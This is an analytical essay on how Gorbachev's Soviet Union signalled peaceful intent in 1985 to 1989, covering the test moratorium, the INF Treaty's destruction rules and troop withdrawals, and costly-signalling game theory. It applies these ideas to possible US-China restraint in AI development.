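# Gorbachev's reassurance signals and what they imply for restraint in AI

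## What the Soviet Union did, and why rivals struggle to reassure each other

Between 1985 and 1989 the Soviet Union, led by Mikhail Gorbachev, halted its nuclear tests for a time, let foreign monitors onto its territory, gave up a whole class of missiles, pulled its army out of Afghanistan and announced deep cuts to its forces in Europe. Gorbachev had economic reasons for much of this, since the arms race was straining the Soviet economy, but he also wanted to convince a distrustful United States that Moscow no longer sought to dominate. A reassurance signal is an act or statement meant to convince a rival that one will not exploit or attack it. American officials believed some of the Soviet signals and dismissed others. The United States and China now face a related problem over artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments say they want the technology to stay under control, but they are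 competing to build it, and neither has an easy way to show that it would hold back if the other did.

### The security dilemma

Two states can frighten each other badly even if neither wants war. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds with similar steps.

The dispute over missile defence in the 1980s is a good example. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme for shooting down nuclear missiles in flight, partly from space. Reagan thought of it as a shield, and even as a route to abolishing nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders thought it could help the United States attack. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to hit back after a first strike. A shield would probably fail against thousands of missiles at once, but it might stop the few that survived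 an American attack, and then the United States could strike first without much fear of retaliation.

The obvious Soviet responses to Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), were to keep more missiles or to build weapons that could defeat it, and either would have alarmed Washington. The physicist von Hippel (2026) writes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* that talks on long-range weapons stalled after Reagan announced SDI. Gorbachev at first offered deep cuts only if the United States agreed not to test SDI weapons in space for at least ten years. Reagan refused, and their summit at Reykjavik in October 1986 ended without a deal.

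Each side feared the other more than the facts warranted. According to *Bringing Down the Walls* (Savranskaya, 2014), the CIA had concluded by September 1983 that Soviet military spending was growing by about 2 per cent a year, down from 4 to 5 per cent in the early 1970s, and that weapons purchases were almost flat. Two of Reagan's cabinet secretaries had claimed the opposite. That autumn, Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a NATO first strike and suspected that the NATO exercise Able Archer was cover for one.

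### Two types of state, and why words do not separate them

A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, while a greedy state prefers to exploit its rival even when the rival cooperates. If two security-seeking states could be sure of each other's motives, both could stand down and the dilemma would mostly disappear.

Talk cannot provide that certainty, because security-seeking and greedy states will both say they have no hostile plans. The greedy state says so to get its rival to lower its guard, so a careful listener learns very little from the claim. Wrongly distrusting a peaceful rival wastes money and keeps tension high, but wrongly trusting a greedy one can end in defeat. Governments therefore lean towards suspicion, which a peaceful rival then has to deal with.

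Reagan faced this problem at Reykjavik, where, by Savranskaya's account, he offered ten times to share SDI with the Soviet Union. A shared shield would have met the Soviet objection, but Gorbachev did not believe the offer and replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. A Soviet negotiator, Georgi Arbatov, told his American counterpart that accepting would take "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan was promising that later American governments would share their most advanced technology, and nothing bound them to do so.

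Soviet words met much the same reception. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Savranskaya considers the plan serious, noting that the Soviet General Staff first developed it, but says the West took it for propaganda, which is a little too sweeping. Von Hippel quotes the note Secretary of State George Shultz sent Reagan with the plan, in which Shultz saw serious problems but also expected the world to regard it as a major step.

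A suspicious government can learn from a costly signal, an act that greedy states would perform less often than security-seeking ones because they would lose more by it.

### The Soviet moves, 1985 to 1989

Von Hippel describes the test halt and the seismic stations in this list, and Savranskaya most of the rest.

- 6 August 1985: Gorbachev declared a halt to Soviet nuclear testing, with no American halt in return, and kept to it through 1986.
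- July 1986: Gorbachev's adviser Evgeny Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up earthquake sensors around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, an early sign that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil.
- December 1987: Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished an entire class of missiles and gave each side the right to inspect the other's sites.
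- 1987 to 1989: Gorbachev promised to withdraw from Afghanistan, which Soviet forces had invaded in 1979, and the last troops left in February 1989.
- 7 December 1988: At the United Nations, Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in exchange, and declared that every nation was free to choose its own system.
- 1986 to 1989: At home, Gorbachev released prominent political prisoners, among them the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and scheduled contested national elections for March 1989.

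Washington's view of the Soviet Union had changed a great deal by 1989, though more for some people than for others. At the 1988 summit in the Kremlin, Reagan, who had once called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", declared the Cold War over and called Gorbachev a friend. Several of his officials were more guarded. Shultz and Frank Carlucci, by then defence secretary, opposed a joint statement there ruling out the use of force, because it sounded to them like the détente of the 1970s, the easing of tensions that Reagan had campaigned against. The Pentagon was also resisting a treaty on long-range missiles. President-elect George Bush met Gorbachev about an hour after the UN speech and did not mention the speech.

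Savranskaya concludes that the Cold War had ended by the time Reagan left office and that the two countries' elites no longer saw each other as enemies. Her evidence supports this for Reagan but much less for the incoming administration. She dates the end of the Cold War to the day in May 1988 when Reagan spoke at Moscow State University, a speech she attended as a graduating student. Many Muscovites may well have felt that the Cold War ended then, but the question was still open in Washington.

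It stayed open partly because the Soviet moves had more than one possible explanation. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, gives three explanations for Gorbachev's choices. The first is power: a failing economy forced Moscow to retreat. The second is interest: Gorbachev and the other reformers had revised their idea of what the country needed. Forsberg adds a third, trust, which grows between people through contact and which neither of the other explanations can replace. A greedy state will also cut its army when it runs short of money, so an American official could accept that every Soviet cut was real and still expect the old ambitions to return once Moscow had money again.

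Forsberg tests the trust account on two disputes. Gorbachev let Germany unite inside NATO, a major loss for Moscow, yet refused to return the Kurile Islands to Japan, where less was at stake and the reward for a settlement would have been high. Germany and Japan were about equally powerful, so Soviet weakness alone does not explain the different outcomes well. Forsberg argues that trust had developed with the Germans but not with the Japanese, and that this made the difference. Two cases cannot settle the question, because they differed in many other ways. They also concern Soviet trust in others, whereas the puzzle here is American trust in Moscow.

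Still, the argument is a reason not to treat signals as the whole explanation. Gorbachev's own fear of SDI faded after his first meeting with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985. By the following March he was asking the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, whether it should stop being afraid of the programme. Savranskaya credits both the personal contact and the Soviet scientists who were telling Gorbachev that the system would not work. It is hard to say how much either would have changed his view alone.

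### Five questions to ask of a signal

The Soviet record suggests five features that could make a signal persuasive, and each is easiest to use as a question.

- Would a greedy state find this step more expensive than a security-seeking one? (cost)
- How long would undoing it take, compared with the time the rival needs to notice and respond? (irreversibility)
- Does the sender give up more than it receives, or give up what most threatened the other side? (asymmetry)
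- How far can the rival check for itself that the sender took the step and is keeping to it? (verifiability)
- Does the step fit with what the government is changing at home? (consistency with domestic change)

A single act can do well on some of these and badly on others, as the Soviet test halt of 1985 did. It was asymmetric, because the United States went on testing, and American sensors in Kazakhstan made it easier to check from mid-1986. But it was simple to reverse, because the test site stayed usable and Gorbachev could have ended the halt with an order. How much the Soviet Union gave up is hard to judge from outside, because it depended on how badly the military wanted the tests it was missing. The halt did not lead to an American one. Von Hippel dates Congress's decision to end US testing to September 1992 and treats it as a response to a second moratorium, which Gorbachev declared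 in October 1991 and Russia continued.

### AI, and where the American and Chinese governments stand

An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it usually takes many specialised chips weeks or months. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A compute cap limits how much computation a training run can use or how many chips a country or company can operate.

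The United States and China fear each other's progress in AI partly because of trade and prestige. Their more serious fear is that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others and keep doing so. If AI could provide such a lead, the response window would matter a great deal. This is the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. A government that expects a short window has little reason to wait for proof that its rival has bad intentions.

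Rhetoric and policy in both countries add to the fear. Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe fierce competition over the best models and accusations of AI theft. Washington also restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect those controls to tighten and say that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If they are right, the chip controls could become another security dilemma, in which the United States restricts chips to protect itself, China builds up its own industry for the same reason, and Washington ends up with less leverage over a stronger rival.

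The U.S. and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, from rather different starting points. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated earlier AI talks as one part of a steadier overall relationship, much as it had treated climate. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, focused on national security and technical risk.

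The United States and China held a new round of talks in September 2026, the first official ones devoted to AI alone since Trump returned to office, as Chen (2026) reported beforehand in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls were not discussed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails that same month, a contrast Roytburg (2026) drew at the time in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

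After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later in September, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) kept to "AI". Analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would call for using the channel, or what either side would then have to tell the other.

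On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's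 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how that would work by 28 November.

By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no measure that capped either country's compute or let one country inspect the other's training runs. BigGo Finance reports that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

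## Cost: when an act separates a sincere state from a deceiver

An act is a costly signal if a greedy state would lose more by it than a security-seeking state would, however large or small the losses are. If both kinds of state would be willing to scrap the same ten warships and would lose equally by doing so, a rival who sees the ships scrapped learns nothing about which kind of state it faces, even if the ships were expensive.

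Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a reassuring act need not cost an honest state anything, as long as it is costly to a dishonest one. Cuts to offensive forces come close to this, because an honest state loses only some tanks, while a state that plans to invade its neighbour also loses the means to do so.

In practice the honest state usually gives something up too. Yoder reviews the reassurance signals that other scholars have proposed, including arms cuts, passing up easy conquests and buying only defensive weapons, and finds that most leave even a peaceful sender more exposed to its rival or to a third country. A peaceful but frightened state may therefore settle for a weak signal, which a greedy state can copy without giving up much.

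### How far an act should change a rival's mind

Suppose an American analyst in the mid-1980s thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is security-seeking. The analyst also expects that 80 per cent of security-seeking states in Moscow's position would make a certain troop cut, compared with 20 per cent of greedy states. Moscow then makes the cut.

Suppose 20 of 100 possible Soviet Unions are security-seeking and 80 are greedy, and 16 from each group cut their troops. Half of the states that cut troops are then security-seeking, so an analyst who sees the cut should raise the probability that Moscow is security-seeking from 20 to 50 per cent. If Moscow then does something else that 80 per cent of security-seeking states and 20 per cent of greedy ones would do, and for independent reasons, the probability should rise to 80 per cent.

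The calculation is quicker in odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1:4. Each act multiplies the odds by four, because security-seeking states are four times as likely to perform it, so the first act raises the odds to 1:1 and the second to 4:1.

A colleague who starts at 2 per cent, or odds of 1:49, moves to 4:49 (about 7.5 per cent) after the first act and 16:49 (about 25 per cent) after the second. Only a third act would raise the figure above 50 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show how two officials could see the same Soviet concessions, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to trust Gorbachev. Hawks and doves who also interpret the acts differently have a further reason to disagree.

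The independence condition is hard to meet. If the same budget order led to both acts, the second adds little evidence of sincerity, because anyone who knew the reason for the first could have predicted the second.

### Kydd's reassurance game

The example assumes that greedy states will act less often, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when they would have reason to do so. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, and he discussed Gorbachev's strategy in those terms. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out Kydd's game with simple numbers.

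Two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows its own type but not the other's.

| Outcome | Payoff to a security-seeking state | Payoff to a greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and its rival cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and its rival defects | −1 | −1 |

The types differ only in the top two rows. Both suffer equally when a rival exploits them, but only the greedy state would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it.

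Kydd defines trust as the probability, *t*, that the other state is security-seeking. If the states play only once, a greedy state always defects. A security-seeking state expects a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it should cooperate only when trust is at least 50 per cent. Two security-seeking states whose trust in each other is 20 per cent will both defect and get a payoff of zero.

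Kydd's solution is to have the states play the game twice, so that they can test each other at smaller stakes first. The first round's payoffs are those of the final round multiplied by a weight, α, so α = 0.5 means half the stakes. Each state sees what the other did in the first round before the final round begins.

Whether this works depends on how the benefit of cooperating in the opening round compares with two losses. The benefit is that a security-seeking rival will trust the sender and cooperate in the final round. This is worth 2*t* to either type of sender, because the rival is security-seeking with probability *t* and its cooperation then yields 2, whether the sender is security-seeking and cooperates in return or is greedy and betrays it.

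The prices differ. By cooperating in the opening round a greedy state gives up α whatever its rival does. A security-seeking state loses α if the rival turns out to be greedy but gains α if the rival cooperates, so its expected price is only α(1 − 2*t*). When trust is below one half, the opening move separates the two types if the prize covers the security-seeking state's price but not the greedy state's:

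α(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t* < α

With trust at 20 per cent, the prize is 0.4.

| Opening stakes (α) | Price to a security-seeking state | Price to a greedy state | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Greedy states sometimes cooperate as a bluff |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Only security-seeking states cooperate |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.80 | Neither type cooperates |

At stakes of 0.3 the act is too small to reveal much, and at 0.8 it is too dangerous for a peaceful state to try. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that real acts are almost always either too small or too dangerous. Kydd replies, in a 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, that an act of the right size always exists for security-seeking states, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

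The algebra confirms Kydd's result, but the range of stakes that separates a sincere state from a deceiver can be very narrow. With trust at 20 per cent, any stakes between 0.40 and 0.67 will work. With trust at 2 per cent, the stakes must fall between 0.040 and about 0.042. A government would then have to find an act worth just over 4 per cent of what was finally at stake, and would have to know that its rival valued the act in the same way. No government can measure its own interests that precisely, let alone a rival's, so very distrustful states would find Kydd's result hard to use.

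Much of the danger in the game comes from the −1 payoff, which a state receives only if its rival defects. Acts with more payoff independence, meaning the sender's gain or loss depends less on what its rival does, carry less of that danger.

### Testing the game with real money

Yoder and Haynes tested whether people play the game as Kydd's model predicts. They recruited 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions in a laboratory at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations. Each time, the experimenters paired players at random and told each player their own type and the chance that the other was security-seeking, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Opening stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those of the final round.

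In the final round, security-seeking players earned $1 if both sides cooperated, $0.67 if they exploited a cooperative partner, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if their partner exploited them. Greedy players earned $1 for exploiting a cooperative partner and $0.67 if both cooperated, and their other payoffs were the same. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and said how confident they were.

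The signalling worked in the direction Kydd expected. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the opening stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Players' trust also rose more after a cooperative move that had risked more. Pairs of security-seeking players were most likely to cooperate in the final round when the opening stakes were moderate.

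However, these pairs cooperated in the final round much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that all of them will cooperate. Across all trust levels, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent, at opening stakes of 0.6. Even when players knew there was a two-thirds chance that their partner was security-seeking, the rate never rose above 54 per cent. When the chance was one third, between 60 and 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes.

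Too much suspicion seems to explain a good deal of this. Security-seeking players defected 43.4 per cent of the time even when cooperating had the higher expected payoff. With trust at two thirds and stakes of 0.6, for instance, opening with cooperation had an expected payoff of $0.91, against $0.65 for defecting. The players who defected in these situations were also worse judges of their partners, guessing their type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

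Yoder and Haynes take this as a sign that some people tend to assume the worst and others do not, since many players did take the risk. They allow that experienced policymakers might reason better than students. But policymakers also face a harder problem. The students knew the exact payoffs and the true odds, which never fell below one in three. An official who puts the chance that a rival is peaceful at 20 per cent, or at 2, has no such figures and starts with lower odds than any student faced.

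### Four ways to pay

Signals also differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Quek (2020) combined these two distinctions in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* to identify four kinds of cost. Earlier scholars had mostly worked with sunk costs and tied hands. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI examples here come from that brief.

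- Sunk costs: the sender pays at once and cannot recover the money, whatever it does later. A government might build large facilities for testing AI models.
- Installment costs: the sender commits itself to paying in the future, in one payment or many, again whatever else it does. It might keep running accounting tools that track how data centres use their AI chips.
- Tied hands: the sender pays only if it breaks its word. It might promise in public to test its AI models, and would then lose face by skipping the tests.
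- Reducible costs: the sender pays now but can earn the cost back by doing what it said it would. It might invest in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow, and get the value back later if it really does use AI with care.

One act can involve several of these kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The Soviet moves also combined different costs. Under the INF Treaty, Moscow destroyed missiles, which was a sunk cost, and agreed to host American inspectors, which was an installment cost. Gorbachev's promise at the United Nations to cut troops tied his hands to some extent, because breaking it would have embarrassed him before a world audience.

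The CSET brief describes costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. It also doesn't compare the cost to a sincere state with the cost to a deceiver, and without that comparison it is easy to mistake an expensive AI policy for a reassuring one. A greedy state would also want good testing facilities and interpretable models, because it needs its AI weapons to work. Spending on AI also tends to buy capability, which makes it a doubtful sacrifice.

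Chip accounting looks more promising, provided the rival can see the accounts, because a state that hopes to gain a decisive lead through a secret training run has more to lose from them than a state with no such plan. This judgement is an inference from the incentives, not a finding of the brief. However, a government can stop paying installment costs, and Quek notes that it may therefore also have to tie its hands to convince others that the payments will continue.

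Quek also tested how believable each kind of cost makes a threat, in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and the size of that cost, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

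| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs raised belief no more than no cost did, except when they were reducible. People may have taken a low cost as a sign that the sender was unwilling to bear a high one. High costs clearly raised belief when they were sunk or reducible, and raised it more modestly for tied hands. For installment costs, the difference between high cost and no cost could have been due to chance. People seem to discount costs that the sender has yet to incur.

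These were threats, and promises of restraint may work differently. Tied hands are the most doubtful case, because they rely on somebody punishing a leader who breaks a promise. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to a rival than for backing down from a threat, or not at all. An American president who promised to hold back on AI and then broke the promise in order to stay ahead of China might well gain support at home. If Beijing expects that, the promise will not reassure it much.

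Reducible costs did best in Quek's tests, and they could perhaps be adapted to AI restraint. A government could place a large deposit with a third country and get part of it back each year that inspectors confirmed it had kept its promise. We don't know whether a rival would find this as convincing as Quek's respondents found a refundable threat. The deposit would also have to be very large if breaking the promise could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

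### Did the Soviet Union have to cut anyway?

A greedy state short of money might have made Gorbachev's cuts too, which is a serious problem for treating them as a costly signal. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make the most detailed case that Moscow could no longer afford its position in the world, though they were explaining Soviet policy, not American beliefs about it.

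In the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent roughly 40 per cent of its budget on defence. This was 15 to 20 per cent of GDP, at least four times the American share. Economic growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. The country was also missing the electronics revolution. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that Moscow would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

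Their most telling evidence comes from hardliners. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who later joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, said afterwards that the country lacked the power to oppose the West and had to keep reducing its weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who killed himself when the coup failed, had written that the Soviet economy could no longer support military confrontation after 1985. Neither man shared Gorbachev's broader outlook. If people like them accepted the cuts, a greedier leadership might have made similar ones.

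Suppose, in the worked example, that economic decline raises the share of greedy states that would act from 20 to 60 per cent, while the share of security-seeking states stays at 80. An analyst who starts out 20 per cent confident that the state is security-seeking now rises only to 25 per cent after one act and about 31 per cent after two, compared with 50 and 80 under the original figures. The figure for two acts may still be too high, because the same shortage of money could lie behind both, in which case they would not be independent. If greedy states were just as likely to act as security-seeking ones, the analyst's belief should not change at all.

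The timing partly supports both sides. Gorbachev began by raising military spending in the plan for 1986 to 1990, escalating the war in Afghanistan and sending more arms to Soviet clients, so decline did not force him to cut back at once. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that he still hoped to revive the economy then, and that his foreign policy became radical only when that hope failed. The budget deficit grew from 2.4 per cent of GDP in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988, the year of the UN speech, so the timing of the largest troop cuts favours their account.

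Economic pressure is a weaker explanation for the nuclear test halt of August 1985, which Gorbachev began while he was still planning to increase military spending. For the INF Treaty, the evidence is mixed. Akhromeev told George Shultz in December 1987 that Moscow had accepted such a lopsided deal because of trouble at home. But a shortage of money does not explain very well why Moscow let American inspectors in, since hosting them saved nothing. Moscow also wanted Western technology and investment, which gave it another material reason to appear cooperative, so even the inspections may have had an economic motive.

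The hardliners' acceptance of the cuts is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Yazov and Akhromeev went along with a policy Gorbachev was already pursuing, which is easier than ordering cuts themselves. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that they cannot tell how far such men wanted to retrench, and they report that many hardliners fought particular concessions, such as including the Oka missile in the INF talks. The hardliners' record therefore suggests that an observer could learn rather little from the overall retreat and more from the terms Gorbachev accepted over their objections.

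Brooks and Wohlforth say that material pressure explains the general direction of Soviet policy but not every decision or bargaining position, and that ideas may matter more for the details. English argues in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that they still give material causes too much weight and the reformers around Gorbachev too little. Brooks and Wohlforth replied in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), and the dispute over causes is unlikely to end soon. An American official did not need to settle it, only to ask which Soviet acts a greedy but impoverished state would have avoided.

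Kydd's game gives a rough idea of how large such an act would have to be. With trust at 20 per cent, opening stakes between 0.40 and 0.67 separated the types. If cooperating also saves either type 0.2 in military spending, both lose less by cooperating, so a greedy state would now gain by bluffing at stakes of 0.5. The range that separates the types rises to between 0.60 and 1.00. A state in economic trouble can still reassure its rival, but it has to give up more than its budget requires.

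Gorbachev seems to have understood the difficulty. When the Politburo discussed after the UN speech whether to publish the true defence burden, he argued against it, saying the cuts would look absurdly small if people at home and abroad knew how much the military cost. A state short of chips that offered to limit its AI training would face the same suspicion. To be believed, it would have to set the limit well below what its chips already allowed.

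## Irreversibility and asymmetry: cuts that were hard to undo and larger than the other side's

A state's sacrifice can show a rival what it wants now, but its aims and leaders can change. An American planner who trusted Gorbachev completely in 1988 still had to consider what a hardline successor could do with the remaining forces. The attempted coup of 1991 showed that this worry was reasonable.

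An irreversible step protects against this, but how irreversible it is depends on both how fast the sender can undo it and how fast the rival can respond. Suppose Moscow needed six weeks to bring an army back to the West German border. The withdrawal would protect NATO well enough, even though it was reversible, if NATO needed four weeks to spot the move and get ready, but not if it needed ten.

A step can be irreversible without being costly, or costly without being irreversible, though the two are easy to confuse. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) covers both features in its definition of a costly action, which is one that uses up significant resources the state cannot recover or severely limits what the state can decide later. A navy that scraps rusting ships it was about to retire can't get them back, but it has given up almost nothing. A state can also spend heavily every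 month to keep a promise that it could drop tomorrow.

### The test moratorium

Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, which began in August 1985, was a promise of that kind. Fieldhouse and Norris record in *Nuclear explosions* that he extended it four times in 1986, when the United States carried out 14 tests and the Soviet Union none.

The testing halt was easy to reverse. On 10 April 1986 the United States conducted a nuclear test code-named Mighty Oak, and the next day Moscow declared itself free to test again. It did not resume testing, and on 14 May, in a television speech about the Chernobyl reactor accident, Gorbachev extended the halt to August. In August he extended it to the end of the year.

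By December 1986, Gorbachev's officials wanted to end the moratorium on nuclear testing. A secret memo to the Communist Party's Central Committee, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that extending it might harm Soviet security. Its five signatories proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987 and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. They planned to test at roughly the old rate to keep the goodwill the halt had won. They also wanted to announce the decision late in the week, when Western media covered world events most fully.

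After the United States conducted a nuclear test in early February 1987, Gorbachev said that the moratorium no longer bound him, according to NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing*. The Soviet Union tested later that month. By September it had conducted 16 tests since the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*, compared with nine in 1985 before the halt began. Nineteen months without a test had not visibly reduced the Soviet Union's ability to test.

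How much the testing halt set back the Soviet military is harder to judge. In The Christian Science Monitor's *End to Soviet test ban*, a Soviet general, Gely Batenin, denied that it had weakened the country but said it had come close to upsetting military parity. He was defending the decision to resume testing, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter's report that NATO specialists believed Moscow had finished the tests it needed for two new long-range missiles before the halt. If they were right, the halt set the Soviet military back little in its first months and more as it was extended.

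A sudden end to the Soviet testing halt posed little danger to the United States, because the Americans had kept testing throughout and Moscow could not have gained a lead by resuming. But for the same reason, the halt gave the United States little protection to lose.

### Missiles under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers. It also banned them from making or flight-testing any more.

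The negotiators took great care over the word "destroy". An annex, the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), set out what each side had to do to every type of equipment, in order "to preclude the possibility of restoration". For the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile, crews had to:

- blow up the missile or burn its stages;
- crush or flatten the front section;
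- cut the launcher's erecting mechanism and its supports in two, at places that were not assembly joints, so that nobody could simply bolt them together again;
- saw at least 78 centimetres off the vehicle behind the rear axle.

Even the foundations of fixed shelters had to come out of the ground.

The protocol let each country remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance parts before a missile reached the destruction site. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, notes that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling warheads. The Soviet Union therefore lost the means of delivering these warheads at medium range but could keep the nuclear explosives and fit them to other weapons. It could also aim some of its long-range missiles, which the treaty did not cover, at European cities.

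Leaving the treaty was much quicker than rebuilding the missiles would have been. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* explains that either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used that clause in 2019. A government that left in 1992 would have had no missiles of this kind and no launchers. To rebuild a force of several hundred missiles, it would have had to reopen production, run flight tests and train crews. That would probably have taken years, and its rival would have been free to do the same.

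### Troops leaving Eastern Europe

The cuts in Europe were harder to undo than the test halt but easier to undo than the destruction of missiles. In his UN speech of 7 December, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session*, Gorbachev (1988) promised to reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whatever happened in the Vienna arms talks then being prepared. He would withdraw 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks, and the assault-landing and river-crossing forces from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Six tank divisions would leave those countries and disband by 1991. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks and take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Across the whole European theatre, including the western Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft.

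The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgements of the American intelligence agencies, worked out what this meant in Central Europe. The figures below come from its 1990 paper, *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact*. The tank figure is slightly higher than the one in the speech because Moscow later included its forces in Poland.

| Soviet forces in Central Europe | Before the cuts | To be withdrawn | Share |
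|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Tanks | 10,600 | 5,300 | 50% |
| Combat aircraft | 1,600 | 320 | 20% |
| Troops | 600,000 | 50,000 | 8% |

By January 1990 at least half of the promised tanks and about 60 per cent of the promised aircraft had left.

However, Moscow did not destroy the tanks it withdrew. Marshal Akhromeev had said in January 1989 that the army would destroy all 5,000, but in May the chief of the General Staff reserved the right to keep some. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) found that the withdrawn tanks were replacing older models inside the Soviet Union. It noted that Moscow had no formal obligation to finish the withdrawal and could adjust it along the way. Half of the light bombers stationed furthest forward had moved only as far as the western Soviet Union and could have returned quickly.

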